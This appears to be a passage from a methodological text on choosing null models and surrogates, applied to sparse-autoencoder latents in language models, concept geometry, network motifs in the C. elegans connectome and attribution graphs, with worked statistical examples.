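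The directions of individual latents all affected the output more than isotropic directions did. Whether they also had more effect than covariance-matched directions depended on the type of SAE and on how many latents it used per token. SAEs with fewer active latents had more influential directions. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output and so might be expected to find the directions that matter most. The latents of these SAEs did not have stronger effects than those of ordinary SAEs. They suspect that the end-to-end directions are more isotropic. If so, the size of an effect may depend more on where a direction lies relative to the activations' covariance than on what the latent represents.

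### Artificial activations made of latents

Real activations may have structure that a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance lacks. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by building artificial activations from an SAE's dictionary. They asked whether an activation is just a "bag" of latents, so that any combination of latents would make a realistic activation.

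They moved a real activation at an early layer gradually towards a target and recorded how far the final layer's activation shifted. It typically shifts little at first and then jumps. Their test statistic was the step at which the shift grew fastest, which they recorded for 1,000 paths towards each kind of target. They compared two sets of steps using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

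They tried the experiment with steps of a fixed length, and again with each path divided into 100 equal steps however long it was:

| Target of the push | Mean step of fastest rise (fixed length) | Distance from real targets (fixed length) | Distance from real targets (equal division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
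| Latents chosen at random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for how often they fire | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents also matched for the angles between them | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of artificial activation copy the strengths of the latents active in a real activation, but they differ in which latents receive those strengths. With fixed steps, each added constraint brings the behaviour closer to that of real targets. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between latents matter and that activations are more than bags of latents.

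The last column makes this less convincing. When every path has the same number of steps, latents chosen at random come closer to the real targets than either of the more careful constructions, although the paper's text ranks them below both. The paper explains that activations built only to match firing frequency lie further from the starting point, so reaching them takes more steps of a fixed size. Much of the advantage from matching the angles may therefore come from matching the distance. The covariance-matched points are still the least realistic in both columns, which is better evidence that the SAE's dictionary captures something a covariance doesn't.

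A second experiment also supports the original conclusion. Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, where a small push in any direction hardly changes the final layer. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed each kind of activation towards random points and recorded how soon the final layer had moved by a set amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Surrogates matched for angles had plateaus about as flat as those of covariance-matched random points, and surrogates matched only for frequency had less flat ones. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. All of these surrogates therefore lack some property of real activations, possibly the tendency of certain latents to occur together, which the researchers did not match. The experiment used one layer of one small model and ten-token prompts, and the pattern has yet to be tested in larger models.

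### Mammals, birds and random words

Some researchers make stronger claims, about the shapes that groups of concepts form. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model's computation. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, called its unembedding, and the model scores the token as a candidate for the next one by taking the dot product of this vector with the model's final activation, which measures how well the two align.

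Their theory starts from what a direction for "animal" ought to do. Moving an activation along it should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. From this they prove that the vector for a parent category is perpendicular to the difference between a child's vector and the parent's. In symbols, if w stands for animal and z for mammal,

w · (z − w) = 0.

They also represent a set of alternatives as a polytope, a solid shape with one corner for each alternative. For example, the four alternatives mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron.

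These results hold only after whitening, a transformation that gives the vocabulary's unembeddings equal variance in every direction. Isotropic random directions are then a reasonable comparison, because the covariance to be matched is also isotropic. Whitening also means that unrelated vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular. Gemma-2B, the study's main model, has 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02.

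*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both the right angles and the polytopes arise trivially in spaces with so many dimensions. It made up categories from random words, and these formed the same kind of shape as the animals. The objection is clearly right about the shape, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane.

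The claim that words gather at the corners can be tested only on words that weren't used to define the corners. Suppose we average the whitened vectors of 50 random words and measure how far each word extends along this average, on a scale where the average itself scores 1. The 50 words score about 1 and all other words about 0, with a spread of √(50/2,048), or 0.16, in both groups. The random category looks well separated because each of its words contributed a fiftieth of the average, and in 2,048 dimensions a word's overlap with itself is much larger than its overlap with the others.

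The version of the paper that Park and colleagues published at a 2025 conference includes controls that address much of this. They used 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining 30% scored close to 1, but when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0. Words in a real category therefore share a direction, including words that weren't used to estimate it. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, but not in the shuffled data.

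One control for the right angles replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine was then far from 0. This rules out that unrelated vectors would also satisfy the equation. But they were bound to fail, because the random category's vector appears in both of the vectors being compared, once with a minus sign. If z and w are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between w and z − w is −0.71. Heimersheim and Mendel's directions had such large effects for the same reason.

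In a stricter control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings but kept the word lists, so every word in a child category still belonged to its parent. The right angles remained. Park and colleagues show that any nested lists of random words would be "hierarchically orthogonal". Suppose the parent has N random words in d dimensions, and the child has a subset of them. The dot product of the two averages is about d/N, because only the shared words contribute. The squared length of the parent's average is also about d/N, so the parent's average is roughly orthogonal to the difference between the two averages.

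To break the nesting, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from an independent selection of 70% of its words. The vectors from the shuffled data were then no longer at right angles, with cosines of around −0.2, while those from the real unembeddings still were. Adapted to these partial lists, the calculation above gives a cosine of −0.16 if the child has a quarter of the parent's words and −0.24 if it has half, so the shuffled result is what we would expect from random words. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

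That seems right, but the shuffle destroys the meaning of both the parent and the child. A closer control would keep the real animal words and replace "mammal" with a random selection of animals. Those would share the animal direction as much as real mammals do, so the cosine should again be close to zero. If it is, the right angle shows only that a child's words are, on average, as much like animals as the parent's words are. That is a real property of the model, but less surprising than a special geometry for hierarchies.

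A test of interventions has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues added the direction from plant to animal and calculated how the scores of word pairs changed, using the same words that had defined the direction. Scores for animal words rose by 5.1 relative to plant words, while the difference between mammals and reptiles changed by −0.06 on average. Two unrelated lists of 150 random words would give a rise of about √(2 × 2,048/150), or 5.2, and random sublists within one of them would show an average change near zero. The test would be much more informative on held-out words.

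The ring of months that some researchers report has the opposite problem. If the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls as that distance grows, the months will form a ring along the two main directions of variation. A surrogate that keeps all the similarities between months therefore always contains the ring, so the test cannot detect anything. A more useful null would keep the similarity between successive months but not the link from December back to January, since a smooth sequence without that link would form an open curve.

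### Rebuilding the axis in every shuffle

Researchers often use the same labels to find a direction and to show that it is meaningful. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests one such direction against several null models, and the results differ between them.

They tested whether language models represent the social scale of a role they are playing. They wrote 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels, from a worried parent at level 1 to the president of the World Bank at level 5. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over 1,200 responses to get one vector. They defined a social-scale axis as the average vector for levels 4 and 5 minus the average for levels 1 and 2. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, roles' positions along this axis rose from level to level, with a rank correlation of 0.947 between position and level. The axis also nearly coincided with the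 first principal component, the direction in which the 75 vectors vary most (cosine 0.972). This component accounted for 52.6% of the variance.

Qin and colleagues ran four nulls with 20,000 random draws each. Three of them rebuild the axis every time, and the fourth keeps the real axis and shuffles only the labels. These are the p-values for Qwen3-8B:

| Null | Match with the first component | Rank correlation | Level 3 in between | Gap between levels 4 and 5 |
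|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all labels, rebuild the axis | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Shuffle only the roles that define the axis, rebuild it | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Build an axis from two random groups of 30 roles | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Keep the real axis, shuffle the labels | – | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.42 |

Depending on the null, the rank correlation ranges from overwhelming evidence to no evidence at the usual threshold. The last null produces the smallest p-value possible with 20,000 draws because it unfairly favors the real labels. Qin and colleagues chose the axis to separate the real high levels from the real low ones, and the shuffled labels are scored on that same axis instead of one chosen for them.

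This advantage can be large even in pure noise. If the 75 role vectors were random points in 4,096 dimensions, an axis built from the labels would still put all 30 high-level roles at one end, all 30 low-level roles at the other and level 3 in the middle, for the same reason that 50 random words look like a category. The rank correlation would average 0.88. Shuffling the labels without rebuilding the axis would give correlations near zero, so the test would almost always return its minimum p-value.

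Rebuilding the axis removes this advantage, because the random versions also get an axis fitted to their own grouping. Repeating a whole search on each surrogate follows the same principle. Qin and colleagues accept that the rebuilt tests give weaker evidence on rank, and they don't treat the full order of the five levels as an independent prediction. Only level 3 was not used to build the axis, and its position between the two ends passes the test. Levels 4 and 5 are not reliably separated under any of the nulls. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09 for the rank correlation when the axis was rebuilt.

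The p-value of 0.13 casts more doubt on the special status of the constructed axis than on the ordering of the roles. An axis built from two random groups doesn't define five levels, so the rank statistic in that null presumably compares positions on the random axis with the real levels. If so, about one random axis in eight orders the real levels at least as well as the constructed axis does. This is likely because more than half of the variance lies along one direction, which follows social scale, and random axes tend to align partly with it.

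A cleaner test of the ordering would place the roles along the first principal component instead of the constructed axis. Computing that component requires no labels, so a test that shuffles the labels would not favour the real ones. The component matches the axis very closely, which suggests that the ordering would pass easily. Passing would still not show that the model represents social scale in particular, since roles at higher levels also tend to involve more authority, more formal language and longer time horizons.

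Testing the axis on new material also avoids the circularity. Qin and colleagues wrote a second set of roles in eight domains, such as housing and healthcare, built the axis from seven and tested it on the eighth. The rank correlation, averaged over the eight domains, was at least 0.89 at every position they examined in both models. But the roles came from a template, so "one national authority" appears at level 5 in every domain. The test therefore shows that the ordering carries over to a new subject, but doesn't show whether it carries over to new wording.

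They also added the axis to the models' activations during generation. On questions that invited a local answer, this raised Llama's responses from 2.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale of how institutional they were. Random directions did not produce the same shift. If those random directions were isotropic, covariance-matched directions would be a harder comparison, as they were for SAE latents in GPT-2.

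## Wiring diagrams: random rewiring that keeps each node's connections

Some claims about a nervous system or a language model concern how its parts are connected, not when they are active. Researchers test these claims on a network, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a map of a nervous system, each node is a neuron, and each edge runs from a neuron to one that receives its signals. A node's degree is its number of connections.

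### Counting small patterns

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, searched networks for small patterns of connection that recur unusually often. If the direction of connections matters, three nodes can be connected in 13 ways and four nodes in 199. The researchers counted each pattern in networks ranging from gene regulation to electronic circuits, and compared the counts with those in randomised copies. They called a pattern a motif if it was significantly more common in the real network.

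Each node in the randomised copies keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing edges. This controls for the fact that a neuron with many connections takes part in many patterns, whichever neurons it connects to. For four-node patterns, the copies also keep the count of every three-node pattern, so that a four-node pattern does not count as unusually frequent merely because it contains a common three-node one.

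A program makes the copies by swapping the ends of edges. Suppose neuron A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. This is a feed-forward loop, because A reaches C both directly and through B. Suppose also that D connects to E. The program picks the edges A→C and D→E and swaps their targets, which gives A→E and D→C. Each neuron still sends and receives as many connections as before, but the loop is gone. If either new edge already exists, the program skips the swap. In a table with senders as rows and receivers as columns, swapping targets is the same operation as the ecologists' checkerboard swap.

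After thousands of swaps, the program counts the patterns again. The usual test statistic is the z-score,

z = (real count − average count in the copies) / standard deviation in the copies.

Milo and colleagues found four motifs in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose nervous system biologists had already mapped. They used the 509 strongest connections, among 252 neurons:

| Pattern | Edges | Real count | Rewired copies | z |
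|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | X→Y, Y→Z, X→Z | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Bi-fan | X→Z, X→W, Y→Z, Y→W | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| Bi-parallel | X→Y, X→Z, Y→W, Z→W | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| Feed-forward loop with an edge leading out | X→Y, X→Z, Y→Z, Z→W | 204 | 80 ± 20 | 6 |

The feed-forward loop and the bi-fan were also motifs in the gene networks of a bacterium and yeast. Milo and colleagues suggested that a feed-forward loop might pass on only signals that last, which would help an animal ignore brief fluctuations. Many of the worm's feed-forward loops do begin at sensory neurons.

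Researchers often convert a z-score into a p-value by assuming that the counts follow a normal distribution, because ranking the real count among 1,000 copies cannot give a p-value below 1/1,001. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) shows that this assumption can fail badly. One published z-score of 2,011.9 would imply a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹. Only finitely many networks have a given set of degrees, and the real network is one of them, so the p-value has a lower limit, which the paper roughly calculates as 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸ for that network. The paper also reports that four runs of the same swapping method on one bacterial gene network gave p-values for a single pattern ranging from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. A z-score is therefore better read as a measure of how far the real network is from its copies than as a probability.

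### Neurons connect to their neighbours

Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) objected in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* that the swaps ignore distance. The worm's neurons connect mostly to others nearby, but in the rewired copies a neuron in the head is as likely to connect to one in the tail as to its neighbour. Stone, a co-author, had proposed the checkerboard score with Alan Roberts.

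Even when connections are random apart from distance, a network can contain far more triangles than its rewired copies. For example, 900 neurons might sit on a 30-by-30 grid, each connecting with probability 1/12 to each of the 48 others in the 7-by-7 square around it, and to none beyond. Each neuron then has four connections on average. If we ignore direction and the edges of the grid, the network should contain about 106 triangles, because two neighbours of the same neuron are often close enough to connect to each other. Rewired copies with the same degrees should contain about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the triangles would get a z-score of around 30.

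Artzy-Randrup and colleagues simulated a similar network, also with 900 nodes, in which the chance of a connection fell smoothly with distance. They counted three of the worm's four motifs (the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel), and all three were significant compared with 2,000 rewired copies. They concluded that the worm's motifs were more likely to result from local connections than from evolution favouring particular patterns for their functions.

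Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"* (2004). Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, then calculated which patterns distance alone would produce. Their paper, *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, showed that some ratios between patterns do not depend on how the chance of a connection falls with distance. For example, a triangle of one-way connections has eight possible sets of directions. Two are feedback loops, in which the arrows run in a circle, and the other six are feed-forward loops. If distance were the whole explanation, feed-forward loops should therefore be three times as common as feedback loops. They were about 22 times as common among all the worm's connections, and there were no feedback loops among the strong connections.

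This is a good argument against distance as the only cause, but it does not rule out distance combined with direction. Itzkovitz and Alon also modelled a network whose connections favour one direction, as they might if signals flow from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons. For patterns without two-way connections, the full worm network had ratios similar to those of a strongly directional model. That model could not explain the worm's two-way connections and did not fit the network of strong connections. Neither side tested the worm against a null model that kept degrees, distances and direction together, so the dispute did not settle how much of the excess needs a functional explanation.

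### Testing against what the field already knows

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* argues that omissions like this are routine. In an evaluation of papers published over five years in ten journals, 56% had at least one analysis that tested a new claim against a null that left out a known fact that would explain the result. The paper extrapolates from that sample to more than three thousand affected studies in a decade, an estimate it calls rough. It did not assess how much the problem mattered to each study's conclusions, and in some studies the faulty test may have been a side issue.

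The proposed remedy is to test new claims against a benchmark model. Researchers list the well-established features of the system, then generate surrogates that match all of them but are otherwise as random as possible. For the mammalian cortex, the paper suggests matching the degree of each region and the division of regions into modules, which are densely interconnected groups.

An invented cortical network shows how the choice of surrogate can change a result. The claim is that the network has a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The statistic for this core is 3.02, which is significant against surrogates that keep only the degrees (median 2.72, p < 0.01). It is not significant against surrogates that also keep the modules (median 3.00, p = 0.36), so the core is a by-product of modules and well-connected regions.

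The null that failed here is essentially the one that Milo and colleagues chose for its strictness. Preserving degrees was a demanding standard for a worm in 2002, but it is too weak a test for a cortex with known modules. Nulls that preserve only the decline in connections with distance leave out both degrees and modules.

Benchmark models depend on agreement about what counts as established, and many parts of neuroscience lack that agreement. They are also open to the Narcissus effect, because a controllable core might have caused the modules to form. The paper accepts that the test can show only whether a claim is redundant, not whether one feature caused the other. Showing that the core came first would require evidence from development or experiments.

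### Shuffling the weights of a trained network

Researchers can test whether a wiring pattern improves an artificial network's performance by building a rewired version and training it. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) did this with a network wired according to a connectome, a map of a real nervous system. The network had seemed better than randomly wired controls, but the advantage disappeared when the controls kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections. Across five rewired networks, each trained from three random starting points, the differences in loss (the error that training reduces) were close to zero. The number of connections at each node could account for the original result, and their finer arrangement added nothing measurable.

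In most artificial networks, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and only the weights differ. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, therefore treated the size of each weight as the strength of a connection. They measured how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Their statistic, the normalised cut, adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group, so a lower value means a more clusterable network.

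In the study, which mainly tested image classifiers, trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random initial weights. They were often, but less consistently, more clusterable than copies of themselves whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The second comparison is more informative because training changes the distribution of weights, and shuffling preserves that distribution. For example, training may leave a few large weights among many small ones, and a network with few strong connections is easier to divide even if those connections are in random places. An earlier paper by the same group, on small networks from which most weights had been removed, found much more clustering when training included dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each step.

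Shuffling weights within layers keeps the order of the layers and the exact set of weights in each, but not the total strength of each neuron's connections. This makes it closer to the controls that gave misleading results about the connectome than to degree-preserving rewiring. The direction of the bias isn't obvious. If removing weights has left some neurons with no connections, the shuffle spreads the remaining connections over more neurons, and a thinly connected random network is easier to divide. The real network would then look less clusterable by comparison than it should. For a network with few remaining weights, a stricter test could swap edges between the same two layers, which keeps every neuron's degree.

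### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a language model arrived at its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the latents active on each token, and the candidates for the next token. Each edge's weight estimates how much one node directly raised or lowered another. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

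It would be natural to look for motifs in these graphs. A latent for France might promote "Paris" both directly and through a latent for capital cities, which is a feed-forward loop. If many prompts produced such loops, a researcher might conclude that the model favours them. If anyone has published a rewiring null for attribution graphs, it isn't well known, so what follows is a proposal. A suitable null would have to keep at least four things:

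- Layer order: a latent can influence only later layers.
- Token order: these models read from left to right, so a latent can influence others on the same token or later ones, but not earlier ones.
- The distribution of edge weights, including their signs. Two routes that both promote a word do something different from two that oppose each other. Fenyves and colleagues took signs into account in the worm and found 56 three-node patterns that were significantly more common than expected and one that was less common.
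- The pruning rule, which has to run on every surrogate as it did on the real graph.

Ordinary swaps break the first two conditions. Suppose one edge runs from layer 3 to layer 10 and another from layer 12 to layer 20. Exchanging their targets gives a valid edge from layer 3 to layer 20, but also an edge from layer 12 back to layer 10, which no model of this kind could contain.

When a graph's edges can only run forward, comparing it with rewired copies that ignore this order makes feed-forward loops look overrepresented. Every triangle in such a graph is a feed-forward loop, as Itzkovitz and Alon note for the extreme case of their directional model, but rewiring turns some triangles into feedback loops. The size of the error can be calculated for a large, sparse graph of N nodes in which each forward edge has probability p. If the nodes are spaced evenly in order from 0 to 1, a node at position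 x has outgoing edges in proportion to 1 − x and incoming edges in proportion to x. After rewiring, the chance of an edge from x to y is about 2p(1 − x)y, whichever node comes first. Averaging over all triples of nodes gives 4p³N³/27 feed-forward loops in the copies and p³N³/6 in the original, which is 9/8 as many. If the copies average 1,000 loops with a standard deviation of about 32, the original would get a z-score of about 4 even though its forward edges were placed at random.

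Artzy-Randrup and colleagues found something similar in simulated networks that grow by adding nodes, where each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Feed-forward loops were significantly more common than in the rewired copies when every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, and significantly less common when the edges had random directions.

The program should reject any swap that creates a backward edge and count the current graph again. Deleting the backward edges after rewiring would leave the surrogates with too few edges, and so too few patterns of every kind. A stricter version swaps the targets of two edges only if those targets are in the same layer and on the same token. No edge can then turn backward, and each sender's edges still span the same numbers of layers and tokens. This would answer the objections about both distance and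 direction.

### Patterns that the degrees already determine

Another mistake is to test a pattern that the rewiring cannot change. A latent with five outgoing edges always has 10 pairs of outgoing edges, just as an island with five species always has 10 pairs of species that occur together. A null model that keeps each node's degree therefore also keeps the number of these pairs.

*Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) shows how easily a researcher can mistake such a count for a discovery. In a network of 17 tourists and 80 sites joined by 637 ratings, 84.7% of the three-node patterns consist of one tourist and two sites, and the rest of one site and two tourists. This share is little evidence of how tourists behave, because it would be 84% even if every tourist had the average number of ratings for a tourist (about 37) and every site had the average for a site (about 8).

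The real count of such a pattern equals the count in every rewired copy, so the z-score's numerator and denominator are both zero. Shao points out that the score is then undefined rather than small. A program that prints 0 instead would mislead readers into thinking that the pattern is about as common as chance predicts, when the test could not have given any other result.

Related constraints apply to patterns that can vary. Wegner (2014), in *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model*, derived equations that link the counts of different patterns when the degrees are fixed. In a graph whose edges all run forward they become very simple. Three connected nodes can form only four patterns: one node sending to two others, one receiving from two others, a chain, or a feed-forward loop. Each feed-forward loop uses up one pair of outgoing edges, one pair of incoming edges and one link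 of a chain. If F is the number of feed-forward loops, then

- open pairs of outgoing edges + F is fixed,
- open pairs of incoming edges + F is fixed,
- open chains + F is fixed.

If the real graph has 30 more feed-forward loops than its average copy, it must have 30 fewer of each of the other three patterns. The four z-scores are therefore equal in size, positive for the feed-forward loop and negative for the other three. A researcher who reported one motif and three "avoided" patterns would be repeating a single result.

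### Pruning and near-duplicate latents

Pruning also favours latents that reach the output by several routes, because they tend to have more total influence than latents with a single route of similar strength. Feed-forward loops provide an extra route, so the pruned graph may contain more of them than the full graph would suggest. Swapping edges in the pruned graph cannot correct for this, because the selection has already happened.

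Pruning first also leaves few possible swaps. If a pruned graph has 300 latents spread over 26 layers and 10 tokens, each combination of layer and token has about one latent on average, so few pairs of targets meet the strict condition. Both problems are reasons to randomise the full graph first and prune it afterwards.

In the full graph, nearly every permitted pair of latents has some edge, so the researcher would shuffle weights instead of swapping edges. Each sending latent's weights could be shuffled among the receiving latents in the same layer and on the same token. This keeps all the weights that each latent sends, but not the total weight that it receives. In a real attribution graph, that total helps determine how active the receiving latent is, so the surrogates would not correspond exactly to any possible computation. Pruning may also leave the surrogates with different numbers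 of edges, in which case the researcher should also compare patterns at a matched number of edges.

Latents can be close in direction as well as in layer and token position. Itzkovitz and Alon point out that a network can have a geometry without being in physical space. Web pages, for instance, tend to link to others in the same language or on the same subject. Two latents in the same layer that point almost the same way will influence nearly the same later latents and so produce many bi-fans, even if the dictionary has just split one feature in two. Merging near-duplicate latents before counting would remove the most obvious cases. If the remaining latents still share part of their directions, a bi-fan may show only that they are similar, and the researcher would need to switch them off separately to find out whether they do different things.

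## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and with random parts

A researcher can also repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights, rather than shuffling data or connections. The researcher runs ordinary text through the random network, trains a new SAE on its activations, then labels and scores the latents as if they came from a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for several sizes of transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Latents from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

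### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in their embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the first layer, and in the weights of the layers that follow:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
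|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Initial weights | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers at every token | Learned |

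In the noise control, a word gets a different embedding each time it occurs, so no latent can respond consistently to a particular word, and labelling the latents should fail.

They trained SAEs with 32 active latents per token and sampled 100 latents from each. For each latent, a language model read passages where the latent was active and wrote a label. The same model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to predict whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

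For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the three random networks, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Dictionary size is probably not the main reason, since varying it from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents for the 160-million-parameter model changed little. It could have mattered because only the larger dictionaries have room for a separate latent for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, which gives the smallest model about 33,000 latents and the largest about 262,000.

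A sample of 100 latents is also too small to show that two average scores are equal. If individual latents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of √2 × 0.15/√100, or about 0.02. The comparison would often miss a true difference of 0.03, but it does rule out the large gap one might expect between a language model and a network that has learned nothing.

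### Matching the size of the weights

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than the initial weights did, even though training started from those initial weights. The difference was clearest in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training can greatly change the size of the weights, and the re-randomised networks preserve the trained sizes.

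Two random networks can give an SAE very different activations to train on, because a layer with larger weights adds a larger contribution to the residual stream. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1, and each of 30 random layers adds a vector at right angles to everything before it. If each addition has length 0.05, the final activation has a cosine of 0.96 with the embedding, so an SAE trained on it gets little information beyond the original token. If each addition has length 0.5, the cosine is 0.34.

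The re-randomised network is the better matched null for a claim about how training arranged the weights, because it removes differences that come only from the weights' size. The match is still loose, since a normal distribution with the right mean and variance won't reproduce, for example, a few unusually large weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would preserve those large weights. Filan and colleagues did much the same when they tested whether networks divide into clusters.

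Trained embeddings already place similar words near each other, so the version that keeps the embeddings shows only what the later layers add.

### Latents for single tokens

Heap and colleagues show a few randomly chosen latents from the largest model. In the version with all its weights re-randomised, two latents each responded to a particular string of letters regardless of its meaning. One was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The other was most active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders".

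Such latents are easy to label, which a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update...* suggested as the reason for the similar scores. If the label is "active on the word 'papers'", the labeller only needs to look for the word. A trained network could have many more interesting latents than a random one and still get the same average score, because abstract latents are harder to describe.

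To separate the two, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, counted over the passages on which it is most active. The token entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With base-2 logarithms, a latent active on one token has an entropy of 0, and a latent equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

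Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million latents from five trained models and found that single-token latents are concentrated in the earliest layer. The first layer is therefore a poor place to look for differences between a trained network and a random one.

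High entropy alone does not indicate quality. The noise control had the highest entropy, but its latents were active on all sorts of tokens and nobody could have described them. Entropy is more useful when considered with the labelling score. In the random networks, latents that were active on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse labels. The trained network also had latents that were active on many different tokens but still had accurate labels, as one would expect of a latent for a concept.

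This suggests that the share of latents with both high entropy and an accurate label is a better test statistic than the average score. Researchers could also compare labelling scores only between latents of similar entropy, so that single-token latents don't obscure a difference among the rest.

Token entropy misses some learned structure. In the trained model, one latent at layer 8 was most active on "Development" in three passages, each time after "Economic". A latent that activates on "Development" only after "Economic" has to use context, but its entropy would be as low as that of a latent that activates on "Development" anywhere. Swapping the preceding word and measuring the change in activation would distinguish the two.

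### Where a random network gets its structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE works at all on a random network. One is that the structure comes from the text. Only a few of the many possible words and topics occur in any passage, so a short list of active items describes it well. In symbols, the input might be

x = Dz + noise,

where z is a long list of mostly zero entries and each column of D is the direction for one of them. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

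Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The list z is the same and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers also apply nonlinear steps, but in a small simulation the output of a random nonlinear network still appeared to have this structure.

The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared this data with normally distributed data of the same mean and standard deviation. Before the data passed through the random layers, SAEs needed far less activity to describe the data made of features than the normally distributed data. Afterwards, the difference was slight. The random layers seemed to make their output fairly sparse regardless of the input.

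Both effects may operate in a full transformer, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. Their five versions include text through trained layers, text through random layers, and noise through trained layers. Comparing these with noise through random layers of the full model, which they did not test, would help to decide. If SAEs reconstructed those activations well, the layers would be producing the sparsity. Labelling should fail whether or not reconstruction succeeds, because a latent can be sparse without having any consistent relation to words.

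### Comparisons in which random networks did worse

Researchers at Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a random single-layer network in 2023. The random network's labelling scores were clearly lower than the trained model's. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread, many latents were for single tokens such as "span" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. The difference may have been clearer because the model was small, since Heap and colleagues also found larger gaps in small models.

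Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that, in models of chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, need not be rare or correspond to any single move in the input. A random network therefore has less structure to carry over from its input. The chess test also differed in that researchers can compute the true state of the board and check latents against it, so a latent gets no credit just for being easy to describe.

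*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on language, supports the idea that the choice of test matters. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Pythia-1B and from the same model with its initial weights. The trained model's SAEs got only slightly higher labelling scores, but they did much better at predicting a concept from a few latents and at removing an unwanted association. To test removal, the researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then switch off the latents most related to gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced data.

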